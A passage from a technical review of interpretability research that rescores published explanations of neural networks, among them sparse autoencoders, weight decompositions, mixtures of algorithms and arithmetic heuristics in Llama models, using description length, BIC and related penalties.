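In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used description length to choose between kinds of dictionaries for DINOv3, a vision model. They grouped directions into blocks so that one concept could occupy several dimensions. Naming a block takes fewer bits than naming each of its directions. For example, naming three of 25,000 directions one by one takes 44 bits, but naming one of 8,333 blocks of three takes 13. In their experiments, blocks gave shorter codes than single directions, and the recovered concepts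 typically had two to four dimensions. Reconstruction error alone could not have determined the block size, because it favours large blocks.

### When the dictionary can be left out

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary's length as fixed and leave it out of the total. This is safe for GPT-2. The dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The autoencoder saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens compared with sending the states directly, and after 2.3 million tokens compared with the lossy code of 1,473 bits, which is still little text by the standards of language models.

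Choosing between two dictionaries requires more data. Suppose doubling the dictionary to 50,000 features lowers the number of active features per token from 65 to 60. This saves 48 bits per token but adds 154 million bits of dictionary, so the larger dictionary shortens the total description only for datasets of more than 3.2 million tokens.

Omitting the bits needed to describe the dictionary could change the result for handwritten digits. The standard training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each. At 5 bits per number, every thousand features would add 65 bits per image, which would favour narrower dictionaries than the published comparison does.

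The description length should include the dictionary if the dictionary can grow with the data. A dictionary that stores every state needs a new entry for each one, and writing that entry takes as many bits as sending the state itself. The one-hot code looks short only because the bits for these entries aren't counted.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) assumes that the sender and receiver have agreed on the autoencoder in advance. This is reasonable only if the autoencoder was fitted to other data. By contrast, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes each dictionary entry by an amount that depends on the entry's largest coefficient and is zero if the entry is never active.

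### Short descriptions of the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes the states a network computes, but not how it computes them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. A second network, trained at the same time, predicts which subcomponents the model needs for each token.

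About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents remained in use, and an average token needed 205. The description is short only for one token at a time. The 10,000 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, while the original matrices contain about 28 million. The 205 needed for an average token contain at most 0.8 million.

One penalty in training reduces the number of subcomponents that each token needs. It does not encourage separating two unrelated jobs that share a subcomponent, because a token that needs either job uses one subcomponent whether or not they are separated. A second penalty encourages this separation by growing slightly faster than the frequency $f$ with which tokens need a subcomponent, roughly as $f\log_2 f$. Bushnaq and colleagues chose it mainly by trial and error but also justify it by counting bits. Rounding a subcomponent's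 numbers causes an error on every token that needs it, so frequently used subcomponents require more precision. If the error grows with the square of the rounding, each number needs about half a bit more whenever the number of uses doubles. The two-part code's $\tfrac12\log_2N$ bits per parameter grow at the same rate.

Neither penalty rules out memorising. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every input, which reproduces the network's output on that input alone. Each input then needs only one component, but the decomposition explains nothing. A combined model with one algorithm per input has the same flaw. To prevent memorising, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when an adversary removes any combination of unneeded subcomponents, wholly or in part, rather than penalising the dictionary.

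The trained decomposition meets this requirement only against a weak adversary. When an adversary searched for a harmful combination for 20 steps, the output's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can add up many tiny effects that are harmless in normal use. But even without an adversary, the model with only the needed subcomponents predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training.

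The network that selects the subcomponents acts as a router, and no penalty applies to its size. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Leaving it out is defensible if the description lists the selected subcomponents for every token, because the reader then doesn't need the rule that selected them. For a new text, however, the reader would need the selecting network or a new search. Naming 205 of 10,000 subcomponents also takes about 1,440 bits, while naming the next token takes fewer than 16. The selection could therefore encode the next token many times over, and the adversary is the main safeguard against this.

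Bushnaq and colleagues report much less feature splitting in their subcomponents than in transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that imitates a layer's computation. In a small transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one close match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in a transcoder eight times as large. The figure for subcomponents was 2.7%. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because many subcomponents may have had no close match at all, let alone two. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their own method with different random seeds, the average best similarity for the same kind of vector was only 0.48, against 0.81 for ordinary transcoders.

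They also call a short description of the parameters "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. Two subcomponents of the same size can interact in simple or complicated ways when their outputs pass through a nonlinear function. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but don't contain enough information to calculate the network's output.

### Descriptions and proofs of the whole computation

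Gauderis and colleagues define a description length for a whole computation, which they draw as boxes joined by wires. The length has a structural part, which covers the diagram and the contents of each box, and an interpretive part, which covers explaining in human terms what the boxes do.

The worked example is a linear classifier that turns 64 input features into scores for two animals and two colours. Each parameter takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

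| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour boxes with a shared input | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same without the shared input to the colour box | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The third decomposition stays shorter than the single box as long as each box or wire takes less than about 75 bits, so the ranking doesn't depend on the exact figure of 16 bits.

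A shorter structure improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretive cost. Gauderis and colleagues prove this rule but don't measure the interpretive cost or report any experiments. They suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to the components people find easy to understand. If the code ranks all components correctly by how easy they are to understand, compression can't make the explanation worse, but someone has to know that ranking before choosing the code.

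Proof length can be used to penalize an explanation's complexity without designing a code for the explanation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its performance. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but the proof is very long if there are many inputs. An explanation can shorten the proof by covering many inputs at once. Where the explanation is only approximate, the proof has to allow for the worst case, which loosens the bound. Ayonrinde and colleagues summarise this work as showing that better understanding leads to shorter proofs.

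The addition task with numbers from 1 to 100 has a million prompts. If a proof could establish that the network first computes P = X + Y and then uses only P and Z, it would need to check just 10,000 pairs of X and Y and 19,900 pairs of P and Z. A short routing rule would add a few case distinctions. With an irregular routing table, the proof would have to treat prompts one by one, which could bring back most of the million cases. The length of the proof therefore already reflects the complexity of the router.

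### What each method charges for

| Method | What it charges for | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | The probe's accuracy on random labels | The probe's size, if it doesn't raise that accuracy |
| Description-length probing | The labels and the probe | The network's states |
| Description-length autoencoders | The active features and their values | The dictionary, and errors below a chosen limit |
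| Parameter decomposition | Errors, and how many subcomponents each token needs and how often | The dictionary and the network that selects from it |
| Compositional description length | The diagram, its contents and their interpretation | Errors below a chosen limit |
| Compact proofs | Every step of the proof | The search for the explanation |

These choices would give the same combined model different complexity penalties. Its algorithms and alignment maps correspond to a dictionary, and its routing table corresponds to the list of active features. Researchers who followed the practice for autoencoders would penalize every entry in the table but not the maps, while those who followed description-length probing would penalize the maps as well.

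## What changes when published mixtures are rescored

No published study appears to have scored a combined model of a neural network by description length, BIC or marginal likelihood. Gauderis and colleagues come closest, but they report no experiments. Researchers use similar scores in causal discovery, which infers causes from observed data. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) uses the marginal likelihood to choose between causal models of two variables, and *Causal Mixture Models* infers how many groups with different causal rules a dataset contains. Neither deals with interventions inside a network.

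All the totals below are therefore new calculations from published figures and stated assumptions, not published results.

### Addition prompts: one outcome each, or all pairs

Pîslar and colleagues plot their scores for addition but don't give the values, so this calculation assumes that P = X + Y alone has an IIA of 70% and that a mixture reaches 95%. It also assumes that the mixture predicts swaps between cells, which their mixture doesn't do. The sender and receiver share a list of the seven algorithms. The rule is the hypothetical one that splits prompts by the size of X, and the table assigns each prompt to one of the seven algorithms.

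| Explanation (calculated bits) | 1,000 swaps, router free | 1,000 swaps, router counted | 999,000 swaps, router free | 999,000 swaps, router counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,807 | 4,807 | 4.80 million | 4.80 million |
| Single algorithm | 2,311 | 2,311 | 2.31 million | 2.31 million |
| Mixture with a rule | 524 | 539 | 0.524 million | 0.524 million |
| Mixture with a table | 524 | 3,331 | 0.524 million | 0.526 million |

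If each prompt is the base of only one swap, counting the router moves the table from first place to last among the three explanations. With all pairs, the table's length hardly matters, as before, and the rule ranks first whether or not the router is counted.

A smaller table does better. One that uses only three of the seven algorithms takes 1,590 bits, which brings the total for 1,000 swaps to 2,114, slightly less than for the single algorithm. But this gain doesn't come from routing. Suppose the receiver gives algorithm j a constant weight $w_j$ on every prompt, and let $q_j(x)$ be the probability that algorithm j gives the outcome x. Then for any route r,

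$$-\log_2\sum_j w_j\,q_j(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 w_r-\log_2 q_r(x)$$

The left side is the number of bits needed to encode the outcome alone, and the right side is the number needed to encode the route and then the outcome. With one outcome per prompt, a routing table therefore can't give a shorter message than constant weights that match how often it uses each algorithm. If P = X + Y is right on 70% of the swaps, two other algorithms are right on 12.5% each, and their predictions always differ, constant weights need about 1,580 bits in total. That message describes a network whose answer usually matches one of three algorithms, but it doesn't specify which algorithm applies to which prompt.

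A table entry becomes useful when the same prompt appears again. Knowing the route saves about one bit per outcome compared with constant weights, so by the third outcome a 2.8-bit entry has saved more bits than it added. When all pairs are used, each prompt takes part in 1,998 swaps.

The defensible count depends on the claim. The 1,000 prompts are the whole task, so a researcher who only wants a compact record of what happens on them can count all 999,000 outcomes. Prompts are the better unit for the broader claim that the network chooses between algorithms by some criterion, because repeated swaps with one prompt test that prompt's table entry many times but give no information about how the network treats other prompts.

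Even with all pairs, much of the table's advantage may not come from a second algorithm. Suppose, as in the first section, that P = X + Y fails whenever either prompt belongs to a group of about 16% of prompts. With a list of those prompts, which takes about 640 bits, the receiver knows which swaps will fail, so the sender doesn't have to mark them. This saves 0.88 bits per swap, about half of the 1.78 bits that the mixture saves. A fair test would compare the mixture with the single algorithm plus this list, as well as with the single algorithm alone.

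The assumption about swaps between cells also matters. Without it, the single algorithm scores better on all pairs, as in the earlier example, even if the router adds no complexity penalty and the mixture is perfect within cells.

### Boolean coverage and the noise baseline

Whether two unrelated algorithms could cover 75% or 88% of the Boolean task's 64 inputs by chance depends on p, the share of pairs that succeed in both directions. Every candidate covered all inputs at a threshold of 0.8, so its average edge weight was at least 0.8. Mixtures still had an advantage at 0.9, which suggests that the single candidates fell short of 0.9. An average edge weight of w allows p to be anywhere from 2w − 1 to w, so the plausible range for p is roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

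| Chance that a pair succeeds (p) | First cell | Second cell | Calculated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 12 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 28 | 21 | 77% |
| 0.94 | 37 | 20 | 89% |

Scattered successes could produce the 75% only at the top of the plausible range, and the 88% only above it. Description length gives a similar result. At p = 0.9, naming two cells that cover 48 inputs (the 75%) takes about as many bits as the cells save. Two cells that cover 56 inputs (the 88%) save about 30 bits more than naming them takes. Choosing the two algorithms from the 12 nontrivial candidates takes another 6 bits, which still leaves a modest gain for the 88%.

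Real failures are structured, though, as in the earlier case, which is more damaging. Two idle parts could already reach 75%. The 88% for OP₂ and V is higher but has a similar weakness. Suppose the part assigned to OP₂ has no influence and the part assigned to V carries the finished answer. In the 32 formulas where the value of X makes no difference, changing OP₂ shouldn't change the answer, and overwriting an idle part doesn't change it. In the other 32, V equals the answer (as in "X and Y" when Y is true), so swapping the answer has the same effect as swapping V. The two algorithms would then cover all 64 inputs with perfect faithfulness, although neither part carries an intermediate value.

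The network's actual parts can't be exactly like this, because a part that carries only the finished answer would give V an average IIA of about 63% over all inputs, and the real average was at least 80%. The coverage doesn't exclude this explanation. Layer 10 is also late enough in a 12-layer network for the answer to be partly available, so a test of V should control for it, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did by replacing the source's answer with a word missing from the base.

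### What BIC charges for an alignment map

Neither calculation so far includes the alignment maps. A k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional state has k(n − k) free parameters, because rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change the subspace. Here n is 4,608 for addition and 15 × 768 = 11,520 for the longer Boolean prompts.

| Map | Free parameters | Calculated BIC penalty | Outcomes without any explanation |
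|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 256 dimensions | 1,114,112 | 11.1 million bits | 4.8 million bits |
| Addition, 64 dimensions | 290,816 | 2.9 million bits | 4.8 million bits |
| Boolean, 256 dimensions | 2,883,584 | 17.3 million bits | 4,096 bits |
| Boolean, 1 dimension | 11,519 | 69,000 bits | 4,096 bits |

The penalties count every ordered pair as an observation, which is the most favourable choice. The Boolean task has 64² = 4,096 such pairs, each with a yes-or-no outcome, so no explanation can save more than 4,096 bits. BIC rejects the 256-dimensional map by a factor of about 4,200, and would also reject a single direction.

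For addition, the 256-dimensional maps fail too, as they did under the two-part code. A 64-dimensional map passes if all pairs count and IIA is high. At 95% IIA, the total is 3.4 million bits, less than the 4.8 million without an explanation. The 64-dimensional map fails at 70% IIA, and with 1,000 outcomes it fails at any IIA.

A mixture has to include a map for each algorithm. Two Boolean maps take 34.6 million bits. In the addition task, the single algorithm with an IIA of 70% leaves 2.3 million bits of outcomes to encode, so a second 64-dimensional map, which takes 2.9 million bits, would add more than it could save. Under this scoring, every published mixture scores worse than its best member, and nearly every member scores worse than no explanation.

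We can learn little about the networks from that verdict. BIC's penalty is unreliable for so many parameters, and it would lead us to reject the Boolean maps even if the network carried each variable exactly as claimed. Leaving the maps out of the total is also unsafe, because flexible maps can fit untrained networks, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found.

### Effective parameters

One alternative is to count only the parameters that affect the predictions. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, defines a mechanism's active dimension as the number of independent ways its predictions can change under small changes to its free parameters. The example is addition modulo p, where sums start again from zero at p. A lookup table stores a separate set of output scores for each pair of numbers and has an active dimension of p²(p − 1). A shared rule uses one set of scores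 for all pairs and has an active dimension of p − 1. For p = 11, the active dimensions are 1,210 and 10, although both mechanisms can make exactly the same predictions.

The penalty then uses half the active dimension instead of BIC's d/2, as long as the remaining directions have no effect at all. This connects the penalty to the learning coefficient of singular models. To find the active dimension of an alignment map, researchers could change each entry of the rotation slightly, record how the network's output probabilities change on every swap, and count the independent patterns of change.

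The 4,096 Boolean swaps allow at most 4,096 such patterns, since each outcome has only one free probability. This reduces the parameter count by a factor of 700, but at 6 bits each the penalty could still reach 24,600 bits. The map saves more bits than its penalty adds only if the true number of effective parameters is much smaller, and nobody has measured that number for these maps. An idle part has an IIA of about 75%. Raising that to 80% saves 360 bits, enough to offset 60 effective parameters, and raising it to 90% saves 1,380 bits, enough to offset 230.

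Lžičař cautions that an exact count treats a tiny effect like a large one, so researchers should also check effect sizes. Lžičař also warns that the active dimension alone can't select a mechanism, because restricting attention to a small subspace automatically lowers it. In the experiments, randomly initialised networks had the same active dimensions as trained ones, which confirms that the active dimension reflects what may vary, not what the network has learned.

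The same paper has a test that adds evidence from interventions. It used small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct internal directions were known. At four intermediate steps, the correct pair of directions predicted the effect of an ablation on held-out inputs almost perfectly, while the incorrect named pairs had relative errors of at least 0.67. But when Lžičař let each candidate mix its two directions freely, which added two degrees of freedom, this difference disappeared in three of the four tasks. Maps with a million degrees of freedom could have the same problem.

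### Learning a map in bits

The prequential code avoids counting parameters. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues, 2021) used it to choose between causal graphs in which neural networks model how each variable depends on its causes. The networks had more parameters than the data could determine, yet the score often recovered the correct graph without a separate complexity penalty.

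For the Boolean maps, one pass through the training data is 32 batches of 128 examples. If a map's early predictions are no worse than a coin flip, each example adds at most one bit until the map has learned. A map that needed half of the first pass to learn would therefore use at most 2,048 extra bits, compared with 17.3 million under BIC. For addition, each batch has 1,280 examples and adds at most 6,153 bits, so a map that needed 20 of the 200 batches to learn would use up to about 123,000 bits.

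These numbers of batches are guesses, because Pîslar and colleagues don't report the loss for each batch, but they show how the verdict on mixtures could change again. A second addition map takes 123,000 bits, which is far less than the 1.78 million bits the mixture would save on all pairs but far more than the 1,784 bits it would save on 1,000 swaps. Someone could also learn the map from a small fraction of the pairs, so measuring the extra bits would be more informative than either bound.

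Choosing which map to report adds few bits by comparison. Pîslar and colleagues trained 312 addition maps across algorithms, layers and dimensions, so identifying one takes about 8 bits.

### Do 44 parameters pay for themselves?

The weighted formula for entity retrieval does much better. Besides the similarity scores, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's answer distribution and the predicted one. In one direction, this is the number of extra bits per answer that a code based on the prediction needs. The figures below use that direction and the same model and task as the similarity scores.

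| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Without lexical | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| Without reflexive | 2.14 | 1.08 | 0.61 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 2.10 | 1.22 | 1.82 |
| Uniform guess | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| All three, measured positional curves | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The calculation assumes the unit is bits. If it were nats (natural logarithms), every saving would be 44% larger. The calculation also counts one answer for each of the 8,000 combinations of positions, instead of all 150 interventions. The penalty is then ½ log₂ 8,000, or 6.5 bits, per parameter and 285 bits for all 44.

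The full formula has 40 more parameters than the positional bell curve alone, which adds 259 bits to its complexity penalty. It saves at least 1.05 bits per answer, or 8,400 bits over all 8,000 answers. About 250 answers would be enough to offset the added penalty, so the full formula still scores better even if most of the answers are redundant.

The lexical term is a closer case when the answer comes first in its group. Removing it lowers the similarity score by only 0.01, but raises the KL divergence by 0.17 bits per answer, or 1,360 bits over 8,000 answers. Encoding the term's 20 weights takes only 130 bits, so it is worth keeping. The drop in similarity can't be compared with those 130 bits because similarity isn't a code length. For the other task and the other model, the KL divergence rises by 0.11 to 0.29 bits per answer, which also justifies keeping the term at 8,000 answers.

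The two measures disagree because code length increases sharply when an answer occurs more often than predicted, whereas the similarity score limits the penalty for any single mistake. When the KL divergence is reversed, removing the lexical term even improves the fit slightly, lowering the divergence from 0.31 to 0.30. The result also depends on the number of independent answers, because with fewer than about 760, the lexical term would not improve the fit enough to outweigh its complexity penalty.

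Removing all 20 weights at once doesn't show that 20 are necessary. For answers in the middle of a group, the learned lexical weights are low at the start of the list, flat in the middle and higher at the end, so three numbers might describe them well enough. Using three instead of 20 would save 110 bits, so over 8,000 answers the shorter version would be better if it lost less than 0.014 bits per answer.

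A more accurate formula can be a worse explanation if it needs many more numbers. In the last row of the table, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the bell curve with the network's measured response to each position. That takes about 380 numbers instead of four, which adds roughly 2,440 bits to the complexity penalty. It saves between 0.08 and 0.12 bits per answer, or at most 960 bits for 8,000 answers. If all 1.2 million interventions counted as independent, the savings would far exceed the added penalty.

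### The position rule and the feature classifier

The same accounting applies to the two routers of Li and colleagues, the position rule (90% IIA) and the feature classifier (98% IIA). With ten possible answers, encoding an outcome takes 0.79 bits with the position rule and 0.20 with the classifier, so the classifier saves 0.58 bits per swap.

The rule takes 10 bits, but the classifier's length is uncertain because Li and colleagues don't state how many features it uses. Suppose both sides already have an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Naming one feature and its weight then takes about 18 bits. If 205 of the 512 prompts qualify and each is the base of one swap, the classifier saves 119 bits, enough to specify about six features. If the swaps use all pairs of those prompts, the saving is enough for about 1,300 features.

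The number of accepted prompts matters just as much. A swap outside the cell incurs a loss of 3.32 bits because the hypothesis makes no prediction there. With one swap per prompt, a classifier that accepted fewer than about 81% as many prompts as the rule would score worse than the rule even if its features added no complexity penalty.

### Which conclusions survive

| Published result | After rescoring | What the verdict depends on |
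|---|---|---|
| Addition mixtures beat single algorithms | Depends on the accounting | A short rule would win under either count, but a full seven-way table wins only if prompts are reused. Without predictions between cells, the mixture loses. |
| Boolean mixture covers 75% | Reverses | Two idle parts would reach the same coverage. |
| Boolean mixture covers 88% | Depends on the accounting | It beats scattered noise if p is at most 0.9, but coverage alone can't exclude a part that carries the finished answer. |
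| Learned alignment maps locate variables | Depends on the accounting | BIC rejects nearly all of them. An effective parameter count or a prequential code might not. |
| Three retrieval mechanisms beat the positional one | Survives | The extra parameters pay for themselves after about 250 answers. |
| The lexical term adds almost nothing when the answer comes first | Reverses | It saves 0.17 bits per answer, which is enough from about 760 independent answers. |
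| Measured positional curves beat the bell curve | Depends on the accounting | They lose with 8,000 answers and win with 1.2 million. |
| The feature classifier beats the position rule | Depends on the accounting | The number of features, the share of prompts accepted and the number of swaps all matter. |

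## Whether a shorter explanation deserves more belief

Ranking explanations by description length is a guide to the truth only if shorter explanations are more likely to be correct. When fit doesn't decide between explanations, researchers need another reason to choose one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) explained the same model by two mechanisms that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

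### From length to probability

The argument for the shorter explanation has three premises:

1. Every hypothesis has some probability before the data arrive, and a description of L bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$.
2. The two hypotheses fit equally well, so they give the observed outcomes the same probability.
3. The description language matches the way training produces networks, so mechanisms with short descriptions really are more common.

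Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=2^{\,L(H_2)-L(H_1)}$$

An explanation that is 10 bits shorter is therefore 1,024 times as probable.

Any code fixed in advance satisfies the first premise, including one that gives absurd hypotheses short names. The second premise is rarely exactly true, and it covers only the interventions in the data. If two hypotheses fit those interventions equally well but predict different results for others, running the other interventions is better than relying on length.

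Part of the argument works without the third premise. Suppose a 15-bit routing rule and a routing table predict every outcome equally well on 1,000 prompts, and the outcomes determine which of seven algorithms each prompt uses. The table must then agree with the rule on every prompt. A network that routed without any pattern would almost never match a rule that short, because at most $2^{15}$ of the roughly $2^{2807}$ possible tables do. Even someone who thinks that 99% of networks route without a pattern should believe the rule here. A table's length makes each particular table improbable in advance, because there are so many possible tables, but it is not a reason to doubt irregular networks in general.

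Choosing between two short formulas does require the third premise. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of online notes, gives a reason to believe something like it. Network architectures have exponentially more weight settings for simple functions than for complex ones, so most training methods will tend to find simple functions. Similarly, if all computer programs up to some large length are equally likely, a program 1,000 bits shorter than another has about $2^{1000}$ times as many versions padded with unused code.

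Even if the counting argument is right, it concerns functions, meaning which answer goes with which input. All the candidates for the addition task compute the same function, so a bias towards simple functions gives no reason to prefer one over another. A similar bias might favour mechanisms that constrain fewer weights, but those mechanisms don't necessarily have the shortest formulas.

For example, the formula for modular addition is short: add two numbers and take the remainder. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between a trained model's neurons and sums of cosines of the two numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such a network represents numbers as angles and adds them, so that a full turn leads back to zero. It combines several frequencies because a single cosine is too flat near its peak to separate neighbouring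 answers. This explanation takes more symbols to write than the remainder formula, but it also predicts what happens when someone alters a single frequency.

According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the tokenizer determines whether this kind of structure emerges in models trained on addition from scratch. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which representations form varies randomly with the optimizer. A prior based only on formula length would not account for these training details.

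### Networks that use many rules at once

A more direct objection is that a network may contain a large collection of special-purpose mechanisms. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied prompts such as "226 - 68 =" in Llama3-8B and three other models. One neuron is active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Many such neurons each raise the right answer's score slightly, and together they make it the highest.

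In Llama3-8B, a circuit of selected components retained 96% of the model's performance when Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each arithmetic operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one type of heuristic. That figure is partly due to flexibility, because they drew up the types after looking at the neurons, and a longer list would match more neurons. They acknowledge that human-defined categories may bias the result.

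Their ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts where that heuristic should apply by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. Removing neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same prompt did far more damage than removing the same number from unrelated heuristics.

This collection resembles the weighted form of a combined model, with a routing condition inside each neuron. It is less clear whether this is the best description. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found a more orderly structure in some of the same models, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. For example, suppose the base prompt is 347 + 231, which equals 578, and the source prompt is 261 + 512, which equals 773. Copying only the units group's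 activations from source to base should change the base answer from 578 to 573.

In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer to exactly the predicted number in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70B version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These rates are far from complete agreement, but chance can't explain them. The base and source differed in every digit of the result, so swapping a group that had no effect would have scored zero.

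The digit account also leaves out carrying. When the source's units produced a carry, the swap mostly changed the units digit but not the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of the digit groups. In a small sample, a neuron that detects even results belonged to the units group, and one that detects results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The same neurons could then count as many heuristics or as parts of three mechanisms, one for each digit, depending on the level of description.

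Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether Llama-3-8B also uses the heuristics for word problems and Python code. They took problems that the model solved in one format but not another, and copied the activations of shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while doing it for random neurons corrected almost none.

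The result supports a shared mechanism, but not necessarily one made of heuristics. The experiment copied neurons from layer 16 onwards, and a linear probe could read the answer in most cases from layer 19, so the transfer may have delivered a finished answer. The heuristic labels were also only partly stable. On average, 31% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the overlap between labels was well above chance.

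### How a penalty can reject the truth

Suppose the network in the addition task really uses 50 special rules, each of which takes 40 bits to state together with its condition. The full set predicts 95% of interventions. A single algorithm takes 36 bits and predicts 70%. With the prices per outcome from the earlier sections, the totals are:

| Independent outcomes | Single algorithm (bits) | True set of 50 rules (bits) |
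|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,190 | 2,262 |
| 1,000 | 2,344 | 2,524 |
| 5,000 | 11,576 | 4,620 |

The false explanation scores better until there are about 1,100 outcomes. After that, the true one scores better by a growing margin, because the complexity penalty on the rules stays fixed while the single algorithm's mistakes accumulate.

Rare rules need the most data. A rule of L bits that applies to a share f of the inputs, and saves s bits whenever it applies, is worth including only if the number of outcomes exceeds

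$$N=\frac{L}{f\,s}$$

A 40-bit rule that saves 4 bits each time it applies must apply 10 times to make up for its length. That takes 1,000 outcomes if the rule covers 1% of the inputs and 10,000 if it covers 0.1%. A penalized explanation of a small sample will therefore contain the common rules and treat the rest as exceptions. When a rule is left out, this shows only that the sample can't support it. The vaguer claim that the network uses many rules doesn't have to specify each of them, so the total for one complete list of 50 rules doesn't count against it.

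This problem would be larger for the heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues. Naming 200 of a layer's 14,336 neurons takes about 1,500 bits, or 24,000 bits for 16 layers. An ablation that records only whether the answer is still right provides at most one bit, so even perfect predictions would need 24,000 independent outcomes to offset the length of the list. The digit groups of Baeumel and colleagues are much larger, but a short rule defines them. Each group contains the neurons whose activity in ordinary runs separates different digit sums by more than a threshold. They tried seven thresholds, so anyone with access to the network needs only 2.8 more bits per group to specify which threshold was used.

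### Blueprint, trace or principle

Description length might also be the wrong thing to minimize if the aim is understanding. Bushnaq thinks it is too early to treat the trade-off between an explanation's length and its precision as a central issue for interpretability, and gives the example of a 17th-century scholar who sees a modern car. The scholar needs an account of how a combustion engine works, not a description of every plate and cable. For language models, the equivalent would be a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write without training a network.

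One respondent replied that this compares the wrong lengths. The brute-force explanation to beat is the program trace, which is every step of running the network on every training example, rather than the list of weights. The respondent cited the work on compact proofs as evidence that understanding comes from compressing the trace. A scholar who knew about sparks and burning fuel could follow a frame-by-frame account of the car and would only have trouble holding it all in mind at once.

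The addition network shows how far apart these lengths are:

| What someone might shorten | Uncompressed or stated in full | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The 124 million weights of GPT-2 small, at 16 bits each | 2 billion bits |
| Program trace | The calculations for all 1,000 prompts | Half a trillion multiplications |
| General principle | "P = X + Y, O = P + Z" | 36 bits |

When researchers cite an explanation's fit to the data as evidence, they have to count the router toward the explanation's complexity, because the fit depends on it. Someone looking for a general principle may not care about the router, since the discovery that a network can switch between two orders of addition would be interesting even without a list of the prompts that use each order.

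Most of the bits in the shortest message may also encode things nobody needs to know. Bushnaq guesses that a large part of GPT-4's weights stores facts and common word sequences. Reading more than a few of these entries would add little to anyone's understanding, but a code for the network's outputs has to include them all.

Other respondents doubted that a short and illuminating account exists. One expected that anything close to Bushnaq's sketch would be disappointing, and that an illuminating account might be extremely complex. Another asked how much performance the sketch could lose, on which tasks, and how many lines it could have. Without such limits, nobody could tell whether a proposed sketch had succeeded.

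### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity:

- **Parsimony** is the number of things the explanation assumes.
- **Conciseness** is its description length.
- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

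The three measures can give different results. A combined model that routes between two algorithms with an irregular table is almost as parsimonious as one that uses a short rule, but far less concise.

*Evaluating Explanations* counts the program trace as a valid explanation because it is causal, accurate and open to refutation. But it is a poor one, because it treats every input separately, compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. The three virtues that matter most in choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that weren't available when the explanation was devised) and being hard to vary.

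The last idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A good explanation shouldn't be easy to adjust when new data contradict it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit improves

$$\log P(D\mid E)-k(E)$$

where k is a measure of complexity. With k as description length and logarithms in base 2, this is the two-part code length with its sign reversed.

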